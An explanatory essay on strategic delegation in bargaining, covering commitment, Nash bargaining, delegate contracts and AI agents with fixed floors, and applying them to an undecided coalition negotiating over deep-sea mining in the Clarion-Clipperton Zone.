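# Bargaining through committed AI agents while one's own values are undecided

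## Commitment, delegates and the weakness of an undecided bargainer

Strategic delegation means appointing a bargainer whose aims differ from one's own to influence how the other side responds. A firm may send a lawyer with a reputation for going to trial, or a government may send an envoy who has no authority to concede. Economists have mostly studied delegation by parties that know what they want. The problem is harder when a party must bargain while still working out what it values, perhaps through an AI agent with a fixed objective.

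Deep-sea mining illustrates the difficulty. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of international seabed between Hawaii and Mexico, is rich in polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal ore that companies want to collect. The International Seabed Authority, the intergovernmental body that oversees mining there, has issued exploration contracts but has no rules for commercial extraction. More than 40 governments support a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks, and much of the Authority's debate has been about whether anyone knows enough to write a mining code at all, according to a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group (*Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026). The Authority's council put the rules off again in July 2026 (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed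 exploration deal*). Meanwhile, the United States, which is not a party to the treaty that established the Authority, has begun to license commercial mining in the zone under its own statute (Mathlouthi, *The plume carries no flag*, 2026).

In a simplified version of the dispute, a coalition of states must agree with one rival on how to divide the zone. The coalition's members are still arguing over whether the seabed is a source of metal or an ecosystem to leave alone. The rival has always demanded 65 percent. The real dispute is more complicated than this two-sided bargain, and some of the Authority's members are sure what they want.

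The coalition is the principal, the party on whose behalf the bargaining takes place. It is an undecided principal because it expects to revise its values and cannot yet say what a good outcome would be. A person or AI agent that it sends to bargain is its delegate, and the delegate's objective, limits and authority make up the mandate. The mandate may include a floor, the worst terms the delegate will accept. The disagreement point is what each side gets if the talks fail.

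### Gaining by giving up options

The classic account of why a delegate might help is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling studied the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, and set aside the search for improvements both can share. Typically, both sides know there is a range of prices they would each prefer to no sale. Whatever price one insists on, the other can reply that it would surely take a little less rather than lose the deal, so the logic of the situation doesn't determine a price. But a bargainer can settle the price by giving up the freedom to retreat. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

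A commitment here is a restriction on one's own later choices that one cannot easily undo. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled thinking of the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. If the seller can see the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer gets his price.

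Schelling noticed that the seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so it has reason to accept. This kind of commitment moves the negotiation to someone else, and it holds only if that person is hard to reach or has little reason to agree to a release.

A bargainer can also commit by using a delegate instead of a bet. Schelling imagined a buyer who acts for a board of directors, with authority to pay up to $16,000, when the directors cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, pressing the buyer is useless, because the buyer cannot offer more. The agent's strength comes from instructions that are visible and hard to change. An agent may also help by having incentives of its own. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly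 than a private citizen can, because the company has to protect its reputation in later cases.

Schelling's example of the United States government is the closest to the seabed coalition. He argued that an executive branch with a free hand in negotiations may find that none of its positions hold, because its partners believe that it would rather concede than end the talks. If Congress has fixed the position by law, and evidently will not reconvene in time to change it, the others must take that position as given, and the executive gets a better deal than it would if it were free to concede.

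Commitment works only if the other side sees and understands the restriction and has not already made an incompatible commitment. If the other side doesn't understand it, the bargainer has given up flexibility for nothing. If the seller has already committed to $19,000, a buyer committed to $16,000 gets no house. Commitments are also usually not absolute. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, which presents a recent formal model that builds on Schelling, treats commitment as how much a party would lose by conceding, and the parties' demands determine how committed they are.

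AI agents might carry out a fixed mandate more dependably than a board that cannot meet. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to follow instructions others can audit. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on early deals over future resources, raises the possibility of AI systems that would enforce an agreement even against the interests of the party that built them. The essay treats this as something advanced AI could enable, but not as workable today.

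### Dividing one dollar

To judge what a commitment is worth, we need some idea of what the parties would get without it. The usual benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash asked which agreement two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill would reach. He assumed that each person's preferences can be measured numerically, on an arbitrary scale, and set three conditions for the agreement. There should be no other available agreement that both people prefer. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. Removing other options should not change their choice, as long as the agreement they would choose stays available. Given the assumption about preferences, the only agreement that meets all three conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over having no deal.

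Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, applies it to the simplest possible case. Two parties divide one dollar, and each cares only about its own money, in proportion to the amount. Without a deal the principal gets π, which lies between 0 and 1, and the other side gets 0. Let x be the principal's share under a deal. The principal then gains x − π and the other side gains 1 − x, so the solution is the x that maximizes

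(x − π)(1 − x) = −x² + (1 + π)x − π.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + π − 2x = 0, and therefore

x = (1 + π)/2.

With π = 0, each side gets 0.5. With π = 0.4, the principal gets 0.7 and the other side 0.3, because a deal adds only 0.6 to what the parties would otherwise have, and they split that gain equally. The principal receives its 0.4 plus 0.3 from the deal.

So every extra cent the principal could secure without a deal adds half a cent to its share of the deal, even though the talks never fail. The benchmark is an idealization, and other solutions exist. When the penalty for conceding is very high, Dutta's model leads to a rule by the economist Ehud Kalai, which compares the parties' gains directly. In the one-dollar case, the equal-gains version of that rule gives the same answer, (1 + π)/2.

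The formula also shows why a principal would want to raise its disagreement point. If it could raise π to 1, it would get the whole dollar. Kirstein points out that such a move must be irrevocable to have any effect, and that this may be hard to arrange when the principal bargains in person. Someone who stands to get 40 cents without a deal will accept 45 if that is the last offer, whatever they said beforehand. A delegate may refuse the same offer if its contract rewards it for holding out.

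### Why indecision may weaken a bargainer

Before a negotiation, the coalition may be unsure about facts, such as how many nodules lie in the zone, and survey ships can help with that. It may also be unsure about its own values, such as how much an undisturbed seabed matters compared with the metal, which no survey will settle. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, call the second kind axiological uncertainty and note that decision theorists have given it far less attention than uncertainty about facts. A principal with this kind of uncertainty is undecided. Being undecided seems likely to weaken a bargainer in at least three ways, though these arguments rest on the logic of bargaining and have not yet been tested.

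An undecided principal cannot name a floor, the least it would accept. Nash assumed that each party "can accurately compare his desires for various things", which the coalition cannot do. Let π be the value to the coalition of leaving the seabed alone. For simplicity, this example assumes that the coalition's share of a deal is worth the same to it whichever values it settles on. If it ends up caring only about metal, π is 0, but if it ends up caring about the ecosystem, π might be 0.4. The rival's demand of 65 percent leaves the coalition 0.35, which is better than no deal if π is 0 and worse if π is 0.4.

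The coalition could average over the two conclusions. If they are equally likely, the expected value of π is 0.2, so the coalition should accept 0.35 if it can get nothing better, and the Nash solution would give it 0.6. Averaging makes sense for a principal that can assign probabilities to its own future values and measure them all on one scale, but many principals can do neither. Even one that can will find the probabilities hard to defend in negotiation, since the rival gains from disputing them.

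An undecided principal can also be easier to persuade, or to outlast. Schelling described how a negotiator may argue an opponent out of a commitment by showing that the opponent has miscalculated it or that its terms are ambiguous. A coalition that is still deliberating wants to hear good reasons for thinking that the ecosystem matters less than it had supposed. But its rival can supply such reasons too, and each one that persuades the coalition lowers what it will settle for. The coalition cannot easily tell whether an argument is an honest contribution to its deliberations, a bargaining move, or both.

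Whether the rival can outlast the coalition depends on what happens during the delay. If nobody mines until there is an agreement, delay suits those who want the seabed left alone, and the coalition's indecision does it little harm. Schelling noted that a party that prefers the status quo may secure it just by being unavailable. Once the rival can start mining by itself, delay no longer preserves the status quo, and the advantage passes to the side that is ready to act.

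Forethought's essay gives an example with much larger stakes, in which waiting can destroy the deal. Two great powers each control 10 units of resources. One of them will eventually win control of 10,000, leaving the other with 1, and at the outset each has an even chance. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, then each values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share would give each of them 5,000. But once one side's chance of winning rises above about 92 percent, it will refuse an even split, so a power that waited to finish reflecting on its values could find that its rival would no longer agree to one. The size of this loss depends on the assumption about orders of magnitude. Powers that valued every unit equally would be almost indifferent between the gamble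 and the even split, and would lose almost nothing by waiting.

The temptation to stop deliberating may be even stronger when the parties can observe one another's thinking. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay on bargaining among such agents, describes a constant pressure to commit quickly, before thinking more.

The coalition's remaining weakness is in its threats. A threat to walk away is credible if the other side believes the coalition would do it. Schelling argued that any loophole the other side can see reduces this belief, so a threat should leave as little as possible to later judgment. His example was the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 its administrators announced that they would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. They had not yet set the base amounts, and setting them would itself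 require judgment. The scheme was therefore not plausible, because nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had gained or lost. A coalition that says it will reject a bad deal, while its members openly disagree about what would make a deal bad, is in a similar position. The rival can expect somebody in the coalition to find a reason to sign.

Indecision could sometimes be a source of strength, however, because a bargainer that cannot make up its mind may also be unable to give in. Deliberation can also improve the deal. In an example from London and Mohseni, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, each sees only a fruit to divide or fight over. On reflection, the arborist realizes that he cares about the seeds and the baker that he cares about the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that leaves both better off than they had expected.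 London and Mohseni's more general result is that when both parties refine their values in this way, their Nash bargains tend to improve for both.

This is a good reason not to cut deliberation short, but it does not remove the weaknesses. London and Mohseni's result concerns parties who both reflect, whereas the coalition's rival has stopped reflecting. The result also concerns how much there is to share, while the coalition's difficulty is mainly with how it is divided, the part of bargaining that Schelling studied. A coalition that thinks for longer may discover that it cares about only a few areas of the seabed and would lose little by giving up the rest. It would still have to hold on to those areas against a rival with a firm demand.

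### Not knowing one's own payoff

Strategic delegation could let the coalition go on deliberating while a delegate with a fixed objective holds firm, but the textbook argument for it assumes that the principal knows its own values, and the coalition does not. Schelling's buyer knows that the house is worth $20,000 to him. He deliberately commits himself to refusing a price of $17,000, which he would otherwise have been glad to pay, and he can work out beforehand what he could gain from the commitment and what he will lose if the seller refuses. Similarly, the principal in Kirstein's model knows π and can calculate how far its delegate's incentives should depart from its own.

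An undecided principal has no such reference point. Suppose the coalition's delegate will accept nothing below $0.60 and the rival will offer no more than $0.50, so the talks fail. If the coalition later concludes that only the metal mattered, the refusal lost it $0.50. If it concludes that the intact seabed was worth $0.40, the loss is $0.10. If it concludes that the seabed was worth $0.55, the delegate was right to refuse. The coalition has to write the mandate before it knows which of these is true.

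## How a delegate with a fixed objective wins a larger share

First suppose the coalition must divide one dollar with the rival and has decided that it cares only about metal, so having no deal is worth nothing to it. If it bargains for itself, the Nash solution gives it half. A delegate can win more than half if it would lose less than the coalition from a failure to agree.

### Paying a delegate to hold out

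Kirstein assumes that the principal cannot simply tell its delegate to accept nothing below 60 cents, because the delegate alone decides what to sign. The principal can only offer a contract that lets the delegate keep a share α of what it wins if there is a deal and pays it a bonus β if the talks fail. The other side can see the contract, and everyone in the model is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about how much money they expect on average.

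Once the delegate takes over the bargaining, its gains replace the principal's in the Nash solution. Let φ be the part of the dollar that the delegate wins. A deal pays it αφ and failure pays it β, so it gains αφ − β by agreeing. The other side gains 1 − φ. The solution is the φ that maximizes

(αφ − β)(1 − φ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives α(1 − φ) − (αφ − β) = 0, and therefore

φ = (α + β)/(2α).

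This equals ½(1 + β/α). The ratio β/α is the delegate's break-even point, because a deal of that size pays it the same as failure would. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the contract makes the delegate refuse anything below 0.5, a minimum the principal could not impose by instruction. The two sides split the remaining 0.5 equally, so the delegate wins 0.75. It keeps 0.15 and the principal gets 0.60, compared with 0.50 without a delegate.

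A larger bonus makes the delegate bargain harder because the delegate loses less if there is no deal. A smaller share has the same effect because it makes a deal worth less relative to the bonus, but this only happens if there is a bonus. If β is zero, φ is one half whatever α is, since a delegate that keeps a tenth of every cent has the same reason to split evenly as one that keeps it all.

The following contracts all assume that the principal gets nothing if the talks fail (π = 0).

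| Share α | Bonus β | Break-even point β/α | Delegate wins | Delegate keeps | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no delegate | – | – | – | – | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Kirstein's principal has to respect three constraints:

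- β ≤ α. Otherwise the delegate would rather see the talks fail than win the whole dollar.
- αφ ≥ u, where u is what the delegate could earn elsewhere. Otherwise it will not take the job.
- (1 − α)φ ≥ (1 + π)/2. Otherwise the principal would do better by bargaining for itself.

The principal wants φ to be large and α to be small. For any α, it should raise the bonus as far as the first constraint allows, to β = α, where the delegate wins everything. It should then lower α until the delegate is just willing to take the job. The best contract is therefore α = β = u. The delegate keeps u, the principal gets 1 − u and the other side gets nothing. With u = 0.1, the principal gets 0.90, as in the last row of the table.

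The principal gains from hiring a delegate on these terms if 1 − u is more than (1 + π)/2, or equivalently if u is less than (1 − π)/2. (The working paper compares 1 − u with (1 − π)/2 here, which is a misprint.) In equilibrium the principal never pays the bonus, because both sides know everything relevant and the talks always succeed.

The best contract would produce no deal if the pie were even one cent smaller than expected. Under it, the delegate is indifferent between winning the whole dollar and winning nothing, and the other side is indifferent between signing and leaving. A cautious principal might prefer the contract with α = 0.11, which costs it about five cents and lets the delegate accept any deal above 0.91.

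In *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, the journal version of the model, Kirstein (2024) adds that the delegate's bargaining skill plays no role in the optimal contract. This makes sense if the delegate breaks even only by winning the whole dollar, because nothing is then left to bargain over.

Kirstein thinks the model may also explain why estate agents work for small commissions. An agent on 6 percent who gets $430,000 for a house instead of $420,000 earns only $600 of the extra $10,000, so she has little reason to risk the sale by bargaining hard. Levitt and Dubner treat this as a puzzle in *Freakonomics*, but Kirstein argues that the small commission makes some sense if the agent's job is to negotiate. This explanation seems incomplete, because estate agents receive nothing when a sale falls through, and in the model a small commission gives the seller no advantage without a bonus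 for failure.

### Other ways to harden a delegate

The usual theory of incentives recommends nearly the opposite contract. To make a risk-neutral agent work hard, the principal should let it keep everything it earns in return for a fixed payment, an arrangement that economists call selling the shop. Bester and Sákovics, in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, study a seller who can hire an intermediary to bargain with a buyer. When nobody can revoke the contract, their seller does best by selling the shop to the intermediary, and captures the whole gain from the bargain, according to Kirstein's summary. (They also study what happens when the contract can change during the talks.)

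A delegate that keeps everything and one that keeps a tenth can be equally stubborn if they break even at the same point. Suppose a delegate must pay its principal 0.90 if there is a deal and may keep the rest. It will refuse anything below 0.90, and an even split of the remaining 0.10 gives it 0.95. The principal gets 0.90 of that, the same as under Kirstein's best contract with u = 0.1. Bester and Sákovics use a model of alternating offers instead of the Nash solution, so these figures only illustrate the principle. The payment has to depend on a deal, because a delegate that paid the 0.90 before the talks could not recover it by refusing an offer, and its bargaining position would be no stronger.

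Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, consider a contract that is common in practice, a minimum price with a commission on anything above it. Their seller hires a delegate before either of them knows what the buyer would pay. The delegate finds this out on meeting the buyer, and the two then bargain. Let the minimum price be r, let the buyer's valuation be v, and let k be the fraction of any surplus that the delegate can win through its own bargaining power. If v is above r, the price is

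r + k(v − r).

The parties treat r as settled and bargain only over the rest. With v = 1 and k = ½, the price is (1 + r)/2, which is Kirstein's result with r in place of β/α. The commission rate doesn't appear in the formula because the delegate breaks even at the minimum price whether it gets 5 or 50 percent of the excess. The seller can therefore choose the rate only to motivate the delegate, and use the minimum price to commit.

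Cai and Cont find this arrangement in American car dealerships. Salesmen typically earn 25 to 30 percent of the gross profit on each car, calculated from the invoice price. The invoice price overstates the dealer's cost, because manufacturers later refund 2 or 3 percent of it and offer other rebates. A salesman therefore refuses to go below the invoice price even when the dealership would still make money on the sale. They also find that a minimum price partly substitutes for a delegate's effort in bargaining. A seller should set a lower minimum for delegates who find it easy to bargain hard, since they will get a good price anyway and a high minimum would only lose sales.

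The delegate's attitude to risk also affects its share. Suppose a delegate values x dollars at √x, so that a guaranteed 25 cents is worth as much to it as a coin toss for a dollar. If the other side is risk-neutral and failure gives both sides nothing, the Nash solution maximizes √x(1 − x), and the delegate wins only one third because it will accept less to avoid the risk of losing the deal. A delegate that likes risk and values x dollars at x² wins two thirds.

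A principal would therefore like its delegate to appear willing to take risks. Segendorff (1998) reviews research on this in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*. Crawford and Varian studied bargainers who can misreport their attitudes to risk under the Nash solution, and found that each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral. In 1992 Dallas Burtraw allowed a broader class of reports and found several equilibria instead of one. In *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, Burtraw (1993) then assumed that instructions reach the delegate imperfectly. In this model, some talks fail and go to a fallback such as arbitration, and attitudes to risk matter less than before but still have some effect.

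Caution can help a party when the agreement might leave it worse off than no deal, because the other side may have to offer it better terms to get it to sign. A seabed agreement could well be like this, since nobody knows what mining will do to the ecosystem.

All these methods work by changing how the delegate values a deal compared with failure. Segendorff's own model adds a way to make failure worse for the other side. Two nations bargain over how much each will contribute to a shared good, such as lower carbon emissions. Each sends a delegate who receives a fixed wage and cares about the outcome like any other citizen. If the delegate also has the authority to decide what its nation does after talks collapse, the principal always gains by choosing someone who cares less about lowering emissions than she does. Such a delegate would contribute little after a breakdown, which would make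 a breakdown worse for the other nation, so that nation agrees to contribute more.

In the one-dollar game, if failure to agree would leave the other side with d instead of zero, the principal's share becomes (1 + π − d)/2. With π = 0 and d = −0.2, the principal gets $0.60. Segendorff's delegates resemble an AI agent more than Kirstein's do, because their toughness comes from their preferences about the outcome and doesn't require a payment scheme.

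### A delegate that needs no wage

Kirstein's contract is an indirect way to create a floor. An AI delegate has no outside income to match, so a principal that controls its objective could set a floor r directly. Extending the model in this way drops Kirstein's assumption that binding instructions are impossible. The floor takes the place of β/α, and the share becomes

(1 + r)/2.

With r = 0.5, the delegate wins 0.75, as in Kirstein's example, but the principal keeps all of it instead of 0.60. With r = 0.8, the share is 0.90. These figures exclude the cost of running the AI.

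The delegate's share depends on how its mandate is worded. The formula (1 + r)/2 requires a delegate that values failure at r, so that it counts only what it wins above r as a gain. A delegate that is only ordered to refuse anything below r gets less. If both sides would otherwise settle on 0.50, forbidding the delegate to accept less than 0.40 removes only outcomes they would not have chosen, so under Nash's conditions it still gets 0.50. If it is forbidden to accept less than 0.60, it gets exactly 0.60, whereas it would get 0.80 if it valued failure at 0.60.

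A coalition that wants the larger share should therefore change its delegate's objective, not just add a limit to its instructions. As with any commitment, the rival must also be able to see the change.

Another doubt is whether current AI models keep to a floor at all. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes two copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 bargaining over a single good. In one exchange, the good cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer. Each copy knew its own figure and that some price would suit both. Yet the study found that in this kind of bargaining, the model sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it with a loss. A model that does this when it knows its break-even point may not hold out for an artificially high floor either.

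### What a floor costs

So far the other side has been willing to give up the whole dollar if necessary, and everyone has known it. In that case a higher floor is always better, up to the limit. But a principal that doesn't know how far the other side will go may set the floor too high and lose a deal that both sides wanted.

Suppose the most that the other side would pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and that failure is worth nothing to the principal. The delegate demands r, take it or leave it. The other side accepts with probability 1 − r, so the demand earns on average

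r(1 − r).

The average payoff, r(1 − r), has derivative 1 − 2r, so the best floor is 0.5. That floor earns 0.25 on average, and half of all talks fail. A floor of 0.9 would earn only 0.09. Each failure loses a deal that would have benefited both sides. The possible gains average 0.5, but the two sides together realize only 0.375, so a quarter of the value is lost even at the principal's best floor.

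Whether 0.25 is a good result depends on what the principal would have got without the floor. Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap (2026), in *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade*, study a seller in the weakest bargaining position, where the buyer names a price and the seller can only accept or refuse. If everyone knows that the good costs the seller nothing, the buyer offers almost nothing and the seller accepts. But if the seller first signs a public, irrevocable contract to pay a third party ruinous damages for accepting less than the monopoly price, the buyer offers that price whenever the good is worth more to it. With buyer valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the monopoly price is 0.5, so the seller's average income rises from about zero to 0.25, although half of the sales that would have gone through without the contract no longer do.

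Basford and colleagues cite Apple's 2010 agreements with large American book publishers as an example of such a public contract. Amazon was selling e-books for $9.99. Under the agreements, Apple would keep 30 percent of each sale and leave pricing to the publishers, who would charge $12.99 to $14.99 for a new release. Newspapers reported the main terms when Apple announced its bookstore, and Basford and colleagues describe the terms as designed to credibly shift pricing power away from Amazon. The agreements later became the core of an antitrust case, so an effective commitment may also be illegal.

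A principal needs a rigid demand less if its delegate can learn what the other side would pay. A delegate that finds out v and splits it equally earns v/2, which also averages 0.25. The take-it-or-leave-it floor earns no more than this and loses half of the deals. The principal does better with a delegate that learns v, refuses anything below its floor, and splits whatever lies above it. Cai and Cont's condition for the best minimum price then gives a floor of (1 − k)/(2 − k). For k = ½, the floor is one third, the principal earns one third on average, and only a third of the talks fail.

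The better the delegate is at bargaining, the lower its floor should be. As k approaches 1, the best floor falls to zero, since a delegate that can win nearly everything needs no commitment. When k is zero, the best floor is the take-it-or-leave-it demand of 0.5.

Cai and Cont also work through a fuller numerical example, in which the delegate must exert effort that the seller cannot observe. The buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 950, so a sale creates an average gain of 480. The following figures compare the best contract that sets a minimum price (between 365 and 390, depending on the delegate) with the best contract when commitment has no effect.

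| | Without commitment | With a minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Talks that fail | none | about 39% |
| Seller's average payoff | 169.6 | 281.3 |
| Buyer's average payoff | 256 | 115 |
| Total gain lost to failed talks | none | about 76 |

The seller's payoff rises by more than 65 percent while the total payoff falls by about 16 percent, so the seller gains at the buyer's expense. A seller who makes many such sales can make up for failed deals with later ones, but a coalition that will negotiate over the Clarion-Clipperton Zone only once cannot.

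### Misdescribing one's wishes to one's own software

A principal that sets an artificial floor misinforms its own delegate. If the coalition gets nothing without a deal but its AI agent bargains as though failure were worth 0.5, the agent is working from a false account of what the coalition wants. People who use automated agents in markets can also be tempted to misinform them, even when the software works as intended.

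*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses games in which each person enters their preferences into a learning algorithm that plays repeatedly on their behalf. The algorithms minimize regret, which means that over time each does about as well as if it had always played the best single action. Users may gain by misreporting their preferences, even though their algorithm learns to respond well to whatever the others do, because what the others do depends partly on how that algorithm plays.

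In one example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost truthfully, each firm's software settles on producing 1/6. The price is then 2/3, and each firm earns 1/36.

Now suppose that the first firm tells its software that a unit costs only 3/8. The software produces 1/4, which is more than it should, given the true cost. The other firm's software responds to the extra supply by cutting production from 1/6 to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, but the first firm now sells so much more that it earns 1/32, an improvement of an eighth. (If both firms misreport as well as they can, each earns only 1/50.)

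The false cost works as a commitment. A firm that could publicly bind itself to produce a large quantity would force its competitor to cut back. The misinformed software has the same effect without an announcement, because the competitor's software learns from what it observes. More generally, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant strategy (an action that is best whatever the others do) gains by misinforming its agent if the player would do better by committing to a different action and letting the others respond.

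Bidding through learning software can also reverse people's usual incentives in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and people who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so people bid less than that. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, find that people who instruct learning software to bid for them have reason to misreport the item's value in a second-price auction but do best by reporting it truthfully in a first-price auction.

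A user therefore sometimes does best by describing itself honestly to its agent. Taksch Dube tested this on commercial language models in July 2026, and the accompanying paper, *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026), sets out a general condition. It compares what a user gets from an honest description with the most it could get from any other description. The difference is the most the user can gain by lying. It is zero exactly when an honest description already leads the agent to the best action for the user that any description could produce. Dube calls an agent that meets this condition loyal.

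Dube had 25 language models from five providers bid on a client's behalf in a simulated first-price auction. The competing bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, so the best bid was half the item's value. Dube then imposed a cap that left bids up to 40 unchanged and counted only 40 percent of anything above that. The models had no information about the cap.

If an item is worth 200 to a client who reports this honestly, a model that bids well offers 100, which the cap reduces to 64. To end up with a bid of 100, the client should claim that the item is worth 380, so that the model offers 190 before the cap is applied. This raises the client's expected gain from about 29 to 33. Clients could gain by exaggerating with all 25 models, and with 17 of them the best exaggeration averaged 1.76 times the true value.

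The effect of a restriction depends on whether it applies before or after the delegate chooses a bid. Dube also gave five of the models a short menu of permitted bids, instead of changing the bid afterwards. Honest descriptions then worked best with four of them. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which tended to pick too high a bid. A principal whose delegate works under someone else's limits, such as an AI provider's safety rules, may therefore be tempted to exaggerate if those limits alter decisions the delegate has already made.

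Dube's condition holds the other side's behaviour fixed, and Dube lists bargaining among the settings still to be studied. In strategic delegation, a principal misinforms its delegate only to change how the other side behaves. Suppose again that the coalition gets nothing without a deal but tells a perfectly loyal delegate that failure is worth 0.5. If the rival sees this and adjusts, the coalition gets 0.75 instead of 0.50. If the rival offers 0.35 and will not move, the misinformed delegate refuses and the coalition gets nothing, whereas an honestly instructed delegate would have accepted the 0.35.

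## Choosing the delegate's objective before the principal's values are settled

A principal that knows its values can describe them honestly to its delegate, or exaggerate them to win more. An undecided principal can do neither, because it has no settled values. The seabed coalition still has to tell its delegate what to bargain for, and it has roughly three options.

The principal could set the delegate's objective using its best guess about what it will end up valuing. If most of its members expect to end up caring mainly about metal, the delegate bargains for metal. This gives the rival a definite objective to bargain with, but if the guess is wrong, the delegate will have traded away what the principal turns out to value.

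The coalition could instead ask for something likely to be useful whatever it concludes, such as money, a fixed share of the zone or a right to block mining in some areas. With such a general claim, it will usually get less of any one thing, because its delegate has less to give up in exchange.

The coalition could instead tell the delegate to pursue whatever the coalition eventually decides it values. This avoids misstating the coalition's values, but gives the delegate nothing definite to hold out for in the meantime. Even an AI system that was very good at learning people's preferences might struggle to learn one that nobody has formed yet. Deferring works better when it covers only part of the mandate. For example, the delegate could secure half of the zone now and leave the coalition to decide later what to do with it.

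### A bet on one good or a floor under both

Suppose the dispute is over two goods, A and B, and only one will turn out to matter to the principal. Good A matters with probability p. If the principal bargains for itself, it gets 0.3 of each good. A delegate fixed on A gives up B entirely and wins 0.8 of A. A delegate with a floor on both goods wins 0.5 of each. The figures are invented, but they reflect how a delegate can win more of one good by conceding the other.

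| | If A matters | If B matters | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delegate fixed on A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8p |
| Delegate with a floor on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The delegate fixed on A beats having no delegate when 0.8p is more than 0.3, which means p must exceed 0.375. It beats the delegate with two floors only when p exceeds 0.625. By the same reasoning, a delegate fixed on B is the best choice when p is below 0.375. When p is between 0.375 and 0.625, the principal should protect both goods.

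Even at p = 0.5, a delegate fixed on A earns 0.4 on average, more than the principal would get by itself. So being undecided is not in itself a reason to go without a delegate. But a principal that only compared this delegate with having none would overlook the delegate with two floors, which is even better.

The averages also leave out risk. At p = 0.7, the delegate fixed on A earns 0.56 on average but leaves the principal with nothing 30% of the time. A cautious principal that values an amount x at √x should prefer this delegate to the two floors only if p is above about 0.79.

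Some principals cannot put a number on p. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar principal, which has no probabilities for the circumstances it may face. This principal judges each rule by its regret, meaning how far the result falls short of what it could have achieved with full information, and picks the rule whose worst regret is smallest. In the two-good example, a principal that knew which good mattered could have won 0.8 of it. The worst regret is therefore 0.8 for the delegate fixed on A, 0.5 for no delegate and 0.3 for the delegate with two floors. Tossing a coin to decide which good to pursue gives an average regret of 0.4 whichever good matters, so the two floors are still the safest choice by this measure.

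The case for a floor on both goods becomes much stronger if the parties can trade later. Suppose the rival values both goods equally and in proportion to the amount. A principal that holds 0.5 of each and then learns that only A matters can offer the rival its 0.5 of B. If it receives x of A in return, it gains x and the rival gains 0.5 − x, so the Nash solution maximizes

x(0.5 − x).

This gives x = 0.25, and the principal gets 0.75 of the good it wants. Similarly, if a delegate won 0.8 of A and B turned out to matter, the principal could exchange that share for 0.4 of B, so it would lose less from a wrong guess. Its average is then 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p), and the delegate fixed on A does better than the two floors only when p exceeds 0.875.

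A deferring mandate could do even better. Suppose the delegate obtains a right to 0.8 of whichever good the principal later names. The principal is then sure of 0.8, and the rival keeps 1.2 units in total. The rival would keep only 1.0 if the delegate took half of each good, so it should prefer this arrangement too. But nobody can use either good until the principal has chosen, and a rival that wants to start work would probably insist on a deadline. If the rival valued one good more than the other, it would also have a reason to influence what the principal concludes.

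The coalition can trade for a good later only if that good still exists. It could sell mining rights it turned out not to want, but it could not buy back an ecosystem after the rival had mined it. This is a reason to set the higher floor on whichever good would be harder to recover, even if that good is less likely to matter.

### No claim suits every set of values

No claim is completely neutral between the coalition's possible conclusions, even a general one. Half of the zone contains roughly half of the metal, but it may contain much less than half of what someone who cares about the ecosystem wants to protect, if sediment from the rival's mines drifts across the boundary. Money would suit a coalition that wanted the metal for its monetary value, but would be poor compensation to one that wanted an undisturbed seabed. If the coalition concludes that nobody should own the seabed, a title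 to half of it would not give the coalition half of what it wanted.

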